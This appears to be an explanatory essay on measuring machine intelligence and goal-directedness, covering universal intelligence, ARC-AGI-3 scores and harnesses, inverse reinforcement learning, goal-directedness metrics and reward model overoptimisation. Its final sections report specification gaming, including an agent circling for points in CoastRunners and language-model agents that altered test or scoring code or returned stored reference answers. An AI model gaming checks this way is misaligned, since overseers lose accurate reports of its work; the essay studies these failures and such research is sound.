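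People might do surprisingly badly on tests of this kind. Legg and Veness mention a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which humans did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that its environments had the kind of random patterns that suit algorithms. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would outscore some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. If people only match Q-learning on a test, the test probably leaves out a lot of what we mean by intelligence.

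### Simple in which language?

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the *reference machine* that runs it. Legg and Hutter answer that this choice barely affects complexity. A program written for one machine can run on another with a translator in front of it, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator.

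A few extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a long string, but in this formula the bits are in the exponent, so a difference of eight changes a weight by a factor of 256. In the example with three environments, suppose we use a different machine with a built-in command for Go, so that Go takes 2 bits and the button that always gives a reward takes 10. The specialist now scores 0.25 and the generalist 0.05, which reverses their order even though neither agent has changed.

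Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any policy a computer can carry out, however foolish, there is a reference machine on which its universal intelligence comes as close as you like to the maximum. Such a machine puts most of the weight on environments where rewards stop forever once the agent departs from that policy. An agent that always does nothing would then score near the maximum, because doing anything else would end its rewards. Leike and Hutter concluded that universal intelligence is entirely subjective.

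Legg and Veness had accepted four years earlier that bad reference machines exist. They argued that a simple, natural machine would give sensible results, and were somewhat reassured that BF was the first and only one they tried. The results stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols on its tape or swapped the order of the reward and the observation. But these are small variations on one machine, so they can't show whether simple, natural machines in general give sensible results.

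After the theorem, the measure is still usable but no longer neutral, because someone has to decide which machines are natural. Legg and Veness discuss what different choices would favour. A machine based on Lisp, a language built around lists, gives more weight to environments that can be described compactly with lists. One based on Prolog, a language for logic, favours logical rules. They also consider a much more complicated machine that resembles the real world, which would weight each challenge by how often an agent is likely to meet it. That would suit most purposes better, but it would first require writing a simulation of the real world.

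### Skill bought with practice

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance, even over many tasks. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently an agent acquires new skills, relative to what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. A designer can use unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge to give a program almost any level of skill at a task without making it able to do anything new.

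Very roughly, Chollet's formula divides how far an agent had to generalise by the sum of its prior knowledge and its experience. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a task that takes 10 units of generalisation, and both start with 20 units of knowledge. If the first needs 5 units of experience and the second needs 500, the first scores 10/25 = 0.40 and the second scores 10/520 = 0.02. The units come from the same theory as Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute these numbers exactly either.

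AlphaGo Zero looks much less impressive by this standard. A person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, but AlphaGo Zero still played like a beginner after roughly twice as many. Human beginners have the advantage of already knowing about objects, space and opponents who want to win. Chollet's formula lowers their score for that knowledge, but it's hard to say by how much.

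Universal intelligence rewards learning, since an agent that learns slowly scores lower. But an agent also gets full credit for knowledge that its designer put in, like the program that guesses two heads from the first round because its designer knew about the biased coins. That is fine for deciding whether to rely on a machine at a familiar task, but Chollet's question is better for predicting how the machine will cope with a new one.

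### Games without instructions

Chollet built a series of tests on this idea, called ARC-AGI. The first two show a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some transformation, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a successor that consists of small video games. (Chollet co-founded the foundation.)

Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were really different, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. This test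 applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)², up to 115%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The table shows a made-up game with five levels.

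| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 |

The weighted total is 5.5 out of 15, or 37%. An agent that missed the last level could score at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it was.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean everyone can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The baseline for a level is the upper-median player among those who completed it, such as the third best of five. People who gave up don't affect the baseline, so a typical person would probably score well below 100%.

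### From half a percent to 100 in eight months

In March 2026 the best AI model on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize's results table listed models from three companies above 97%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the slightly older GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

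These scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes each screen to the model and each move back to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the newer models' scores with the standard harness.

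| Model | Best score in ARC Prize's table | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads in one column and Claude Fable 5.2 in the other, so even the order of the models depends on the harness.

In July, OpenAI complained about the official test conditions for ARC-AGI-3. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every user, but rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark". That seems a fair distinction. A person who forgot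 their reasoning after each move would also do badly, but this wouldn't show that they were unintelligent.

Custom harnesses can raise a model's score without making it better at new games. In one test by the foundation, a harness that researchers built around a few known games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

The way a game is presented to a model can also affect how well it plays. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same opening level in different forms. When given the screen as 4,096 numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture it needed 12 to 24 actions, and when it could also write search programs it needed 6, compared with about 10 for a person. Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, holds models back. However, each condition had only one trial.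 The foundation also disagrees with the conclusion, because models with the right strategy have solved some games from the raw numbers.

Banwait's own system, which ran an open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours, scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with the same base model and the same limits on hardware and time. Frieder's agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. Further training also contributed, so note-taking doesn't explain the whole difference, but a large part of the score comes from what people built around the model.

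ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's definition than a Go match is, but it leaves out much of the experience that the definition counts, because it starts counting at the first move of the test. The foundation believes that practice beforehand undermined its earlier tests. During one of them, Gemini 3 used the correct code for ARC's colours without being told it, which suggests that its training included a lot of ARC data. A company could also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and practise on them. ARC-AGI-3's private games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but not impossible.

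The score also doesn't penalize the amount of thinking. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, most of which take a person a few minutes.

Even so, the results are much better evidence of general ability than a Go title. The models learned the rules of unfamiliar games while playing them, which KataGo cannot do. The models also succeed at very different work. Faisal reports that the organisers credit the same abilities for two recent mathematical results, OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

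### Can a simple reward produce general intelligence?

A simple objective can produce an agent with broad abilities. *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. In one of its examples, a squirrel's reward might be as simple as avoiding hunger, but to get enough nuts the squirrel has to recognise them, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and deal with other squirrels. A robot that had to keep a kitchen clean would face similar demands.

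On this account, an agent's abilities depend on its environment as much as on its reward. Winning at Go requires reading ahead and judging territory, but it doesn't require language, so a program that maximises wins never acquires language. Earning the same reward of 1 for success could require very broad abilities in a world with people in it.

Vamplew and colleagues replied that agents in such a world need several rewards instead of one. That dispute is about whether a single number can express a goal. A more practical objection is that a real learner may be unable to use a reward that would be enough for an ideal one. Singh's own earlier work with Lewis and Barto supports this, since their short-lived agents did better with an extra penalty for thirst.

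The hypothesis is also hard to refute. If an agent's abilities stay narrow, defenders of the hypothesis can always say that the environment was too simple or the training too short. AlphaZero doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, because its games were simple enough for a specialist to master.

Language models are first trained on a simple objective, predicting the next piece of text. This training produces a wide range of abilities, but according to *ARC-AGI-3*, models with only this training still did poorly on the first ARC-AGI test as of March 2026. Progress came from models that reason at length before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation argued then that such models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and training can check answers exactly. Scores since then count against that view, unless the developers trained their models on many similar games.

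Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where they argue that AI is running out of useful human data to imitate and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years. The rewards would come from measurements of the world. An agent that helps someone get fit, for example, might learn from the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a neural network would use the person's feedback to adjust how much each measurement counts.

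This reward is no longer simple, because it combines several aims and a program learns how to weigh them. AlphaProof, one of the main successes the essay cites, could practise on proofs that a computer checked within moments. A fitness agent would have to wait weeks to find out whether its advice had worked, and it could not replay the same person's month with different advice.

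## What if the agent's objective is unknown?

In all the examples so far, the judge knew which objective to use. Someone watching an animal, or a program whose designer isn't available, has only its behaviour to go on. They can't just judge the agent by the objective it achieves most consistently, because everything gets a perfect score on some objective.

### A stone is perfect at being a stone

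To find such an objective, watch what something does and reward exactly that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this reward for a policy π as

*R*<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*) = 1 if π takes action *a* in situation *s*, and 0 otherwise

A Go player who always fills the first empty point from the top left will lose to any beginner, but earns the maximum on this reward at every move. A rock does too, if we count lying still as its action. If the judge may choose the objective after watching the agent, KataGo, the bad Go player and the rock all get the maximum score.

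The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point against the claim that mathematics alone shows advanced AI will pursue goals. The utility function that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees for consistent choices may be just a list of what the agent did. An online reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, discusses his example of a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its twitches and 0 to anything else. But nobody could have used that function to predict the twitches, because they would have to know the twitches already to write it down.

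### One behaviour, many rewards

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that an agent behaves optimally and asked which reward function it is maximising. Their method learns only from the agent's behaviour, unlike a reward model trained on human comparisons. The main difficulty, which they call "degeneracy", is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

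Suppose an agent in a corridor of three squares always moves right, and stays on the right-hand square once it gets there. The reward for each step depends only on the square, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the squares pay *a*, *b* and *c* from left to right, their values under this policy are:

- right: *c* + 0.9*c* + 0.81*c* + … = 10*c*
- middle: *b* + 0.9 × 10*c* = *b* + 9*c*
- left: *a* + 0.9 × (*b* + 9*c*) = *a* + 0.9*b* + 8.1*c*

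The policy is optimal if a step to the left never leads to a higher value. That gives two conditions, *b* ≤ *c* and *a* ≤ 0.1*b* + 0.9*c*, and infinitely many rewards meet both. The table shows four of them.

| Left | Middle | Right | What the agent would be after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | The right-hand square |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | The same, with a penalty for every step elsewhere |
| 1 | −5 | 2 | The right-hand square, though the left one is good too and the middle is terrible |
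| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The last row works for any behaviour whatsoever, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero.

Changing the corridor can narrow the list of possible rewards, but watching the agent in the same corridor for longer won't. If the middle section were three squares long, an agent with the third reward would earn 10 in total by staying on the left and only about 1.9 by crossing, so it would stay. An agent with the first reward would still cross.

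Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. In the corridor, suppose we limit rewards to between −1 and 1 and add up how much the agent would lose by stepping left on each square. The second row of the table then has the largest total, and the row of zeros has the smallest. This convention is sensible, but the agent would behave exactly the same way under the first row.

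### Is a mechanical explanation simpler?

One way to exclude *R*<sub>π</sub> is to allow only simple objectives that reward outcomes and not the actions themselves. The objective has to be simple because the exact consequences of a robot's twitches are outcomes too, so a complex objective could still reward the twitches through their consequences.

The reply to Shah proposes comparing two computer programs that predict the twitching robot's behavior. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the world and works out which action best serves the robot's supposed goal. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so assuming a goal doesn't help predict the robot. Assuming a goal does help with a chess program, because asking what you would do to win is much quicker than working through its code by hand.

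Shah objected that this can reflect the observer's ignorance. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but an engineer has a better model.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can explain a system either by its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison between these two explanations into a calculation. "It wants to reach the ground" explains a falling stone poorly because it doesn't predict the curve of the stone's path, while Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the mechanism "heat when it's too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple to describe. For AlphaGo's neural network, the mechanical description is an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very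 short.

To compare the explanations, Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable the observed actions are under each. *M*<sub>g</sub> is that probability averaged over a set of possible goals, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the probability averaged over a set of mechanical rules. If the two explanations start with equal odds, then

*P*(agent) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

They tested this with a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons were the possible goals, and the agent was allowed to make mistakes. The mechanical rules could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. In the table, *surprise* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

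| Path | Surprise, mechanical rule | Surprise, goal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a goal. The slow path to the blue balloon also counts as goal-seeking, because an agent would be unlikely to get there by accident.

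The results depend on which goals the observer considers. "Stay close to the walls" wasn't one of the four, so the wall-follower had little chance of counting as an agent. The calculation also compares only two explanations, and both may fit the path poorly. It gives the random path a 92% probability of being mechanical, but guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have a surprise of 100 × log 4 = 138.6, which is lower than that of either explanation.

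### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, therefore use random behaviour as the baseline. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is based on how much better an objective predicts an agent's behaviour than chance does. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function *U* that the agent might be maximising.
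2. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the agent actually does.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that gives every action the same probability.

If the agent makes a single decision, the policies in step 2 have the form

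π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) = exp(β × *U*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β × *U*(*s*, *a*′))

where *U*(*s*, *a*) is the expected utility of action *a* in situation *s*, and the sum covers all available actions *a*′. When β is 0, the policy is completely random. As β grows, the policy chooses the best action more and more reliably, while a negative β favours bad actions. With *n* available actions, the measure is

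MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[ log π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ]

where E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour. When there are several decisions, the policies also take later rewards into account, and the terms for all the decisions are added up.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. A piece of cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which side it is on. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives an 80% probability that the mouse goes to the cheese, which requires β = log 2 = 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting left and right with equal probability would give log 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19.

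This number measures evidence. If the mouse gets the cheese in 16 out of 20 trials, that record is about 47 times as probable under the fitted model as under coin flips (exp(20 × 0.193) ≈ 47).

The next table applies the same calculation to other mice, and to a second possible goal of being on the left.

| The mouse | MEG for getting the cheese | MEG for being on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
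| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, like the random mouse, but its behaviour is perfectly predictable once the observer tries the right goal. The last mouse gets the top score for cheese because MEG does not depend on the direction of the effect. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

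MEG deals with two of the earlier problems. A reward of zero everywhere predicts the agent's actions no better than chance, so it always scores 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the result, because halving β then gives the same prediction. But *R*<sub>π</sub> is still a problem, since any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking its own actions. The observer has to exclude it by choosing objectives about something else, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

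In a larger test, an agent had to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it toward the edge. Enlarging the goal from one square to four lowered the MEG of the optimal policy, because more policies now did well by accident. But MEG stayed high when the algorithm could search for the utility function, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal than the real one explained this behaviour well. The search can therefore find an objective that predicts behaviour better than the one the agent was built to maximise.

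These experiments are small, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems. It requires running different policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent's behaviour aren't enough. The score can also change a lot with the agent's circumstances. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment.

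Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise both MEG and attempts to find goals inside a model, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent depends on prior choices, such as where the observer draws the boundary between it and its surroundings. Both papers are right that an observer must make choices, as with the reference machine for universal intelligence. But any observer who chooses the same goal and baseline will get 0.19 for the mouse, so the measurement is still useful if the observer states those choices.

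### Lack of ability, lack of pursuit, or another objective

The mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time, so its MEG for cheese is 0.19, whatever the reason for its behavior. It may have a poor sense of smell. It may smell the cheese perfectly well but sometimes not bother to go to it. Or it may be looking for warmth, and the cheese is usually in the warmer corner.

A low score on an objective always has three possible explanations: the agent lacks the ability, it doesn't use its ability to pursue that objective, or it pursues a different one. KataGo lost to the cyclic attack because it misjudged the position, which is a lack of ability. AlphaGo's half-point win over Ke Jie would look mediocre if judged by its margin, but AlphaGo was maximising its chance of winning.

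Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't tell from behaviour alone which of these explanations is correct. They describe an agent by a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward into a policy, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so a Go player who loses every game could be a bad player trying to win, a brilliant player trying to lose, or someone with no preference who plays from habit.

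More observation doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much either. A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward is very simple, and describing it together with *R*<sub>π</sub> takes hardly more than describing the behaviour itself. Reversing both the planner and the reward also gives the same behaviour with almost no added complexity. The argument about simplicity is less certain than the first, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity. But it supports the conclusion that an observer needs some assumption about the agent that doesn't come from watching it.

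### Measuring ability separately

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make such an assumption. They assume that a language model shows its full ability on a small task, and then check whether it uses that ability when the small task is part of a larger one. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score expected with full use of its abilities − random score)

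This resembles the normalised scores used to compare different objectives, except that the agent's own ability replaces the best possible performance.

In the simplest task, the model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. Averaging nine measurements cuts the error to a third.

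Everitt and colleagues asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding errors of that size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully as it did in the single-block task.

The next table shows two made-up models with five blocks. A random pair of blocks averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17.5 cm.

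| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tower expected from its measuring ability | 17.3 cm | 16.5 cm |
| Tower it actually builds | 16.7 cm | 16.5 cm |
| Score compared with the best possible | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Goal-directedness | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Model A builds taller towers, but Model B makes full use of what it can do.

Three other tasks were similar. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and the researchers separately tested whether it could think of the possible arrangements, work out their heights and pick the best. In another, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of these with measuring.

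The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The results therefore don't show how current models behave.

Most of the eight models performed below their own abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but continued without doing so. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their remaining shortfall may be noise.

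In the building task, goal-directedness did not always match performance. GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but it did no better than the other models on the whole task, so its goal-directedness was lower. Longer prompts didn't explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed below the level predicted from its abilities.

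If a model is also careless in the small tasks, this method counts its carelessness as a lack of ability and rates the model too highly. A model may also understand each part of a task without knowing how to combine them, although this seemed rare in the logs. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that makes little effort from one with another objective. For example, developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times.

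### Looking inside the agent

An agent can also fail because it's wrong about its surroundings. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) therefore explains behaviour by goals and beliefs together, and more than one combination can fit the same behaviour. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may dislike cheese, or may think the cheese is in the other direction.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to read an agent's beliefs directly. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. Even with a complete map given as text, the model's share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. The researchers then trained a separate small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity, and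 it got about 70% of the squares right.

On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but luck probably explains part of the 58%. On an open grid, two of the four directions typically lead toward the goal, so a random move is often a good one. In mazes, where usually only one direction does, the figure was 37%. The researchers also couldn't reliably change the model's moves by altering its internal activity at a single layer, so they haven't shown that the reconstructed map guides its choices.

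They also placed a key on some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. A blurred map doesn't explain such a consistent direction. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from text about games that keys are worth having, and that this belief sometimes competes with the goal in its instructions.

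## When does a high score mean that the objective was wrong?

An agent that fetches useless keys loses time, which lowers its score, so a judge can see that something went wrong. A problem is harder to notice when an agent earns a high score by doing something its designer never wanted. On the usual account, intelligence is measured only by how consistently an agent raises the written score. An agent that finds a flaw in the score therefore counts as more intelligent than one that misses it, even if the first agent serves its designer worse.

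AI researchers call scoring well on the written objective without achieving the intended goal *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and the bicycle agent that rode in circles are examples. A related idea is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For instance, exam results are a fair guide to how well a school teaches until its funding depends on them and the teachers start drilling students on past papers.

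### The boat that didn't finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. Most people think the aim of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other players. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course.

OpenAI trained an agent on these points. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. The agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

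Suppose a full race takes 60 seconds and hits 15 targets worth one point each, while a lap of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and hits three. After 60 seconds, a boat that finishes the race has 15 points and one that keeps circling the lagoon has 18.

OpenAI used the game in an internal benchmark for comparing learning algorithms on racing games. An algorithm that finds the lagoon scores higher on that benchmark than one that learns to race. The score is still evidence of ability, because the timing takes skill and a worse learner might never have found the lagoon. But the benchmark would have been a poor way to choose a program for racing boats.

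DeepMind (2020) attributes the case to faulty reward shaping, since the points for targets changed which policy was best. A potential-based bonus would have avoided this.

### Optimising a reward model too far

Flaws in a reward model are harder to spot than the boat's problem, which its designers could see by watching it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage such flaws do in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

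Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so a large reward model with six billion weights played the part of the people. Gao and colleagues called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment had three steps:

1. The gold model compared pairs of answers from a language model and marked the one it scored higher. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers kept back for testing.
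2. They trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights.
3. They optimised the language model's answers against a small reward model, while the gold model kept score without influencing the process.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. To measure how far either method had gone, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the distribution of answers hasn't changed and grows as it moves away from the original. For best-of-n it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

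gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down later. The table uses the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

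The small reward model's score rises with each row of the table, because the top score in a larger sample is, on average, at least as high as in a smaller one. Someone who saw only that score would pick the last row, which is worse than choosing among ten answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on samples of 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the curve has a slightly different shape, *d*(α − β log *d*), but it also rises and then falls.

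Random errors alone wouldn't explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then 1.5 points better in true quality, on average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. For the true score to drop, the errors must get worse as the answers become more extreme. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

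Larger reward models led to higher peak gold scores, and β fell smoothly as the number of weights grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. A language model with six billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, because a more capable model might have exploited the reward model's errors sooner, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

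### What later work added

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. They proved, for a simplified model, that the true gain grows roughly like

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Once *K* passes log *M*, further optimisation can't bring any more real improvement, because the comparisons don't contain the information. To make use of twice the divergence, a designer needs to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

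They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score and log *M* explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. A straight line explained only 57%. With either logarithmic fit, the returns on extra comparisons diminish very quickly.

Aouad and colleagues also review other work since 2022, in which the same rise and fall appears when developers train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models reduces the problem.

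All these experiments use a model's score as the "truth", so they don't measure any difference between that score and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to *look* as though it was grasping a ball. People preferred what they saw, so even a perfect model of their choices would have rewarded this behavior.

### Cheating on coding tasks

A reward model has errors because it learned from limited data. An automatic check avoids these errors, but a language model that can edit files may be able to tamper with it. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that recent models had altered the test or scoring code in software tasks. Some looked for a stored reference answer and returned it instead of solving the problem.

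*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) points out that developers found most known cases of reward hacking only after the fact, in leading systems that outsiders can't study under controlled conditions. Çağatan and Zhao turned an older set of grid-world safety tests into text so that researchers could run controlled experiments on language models.

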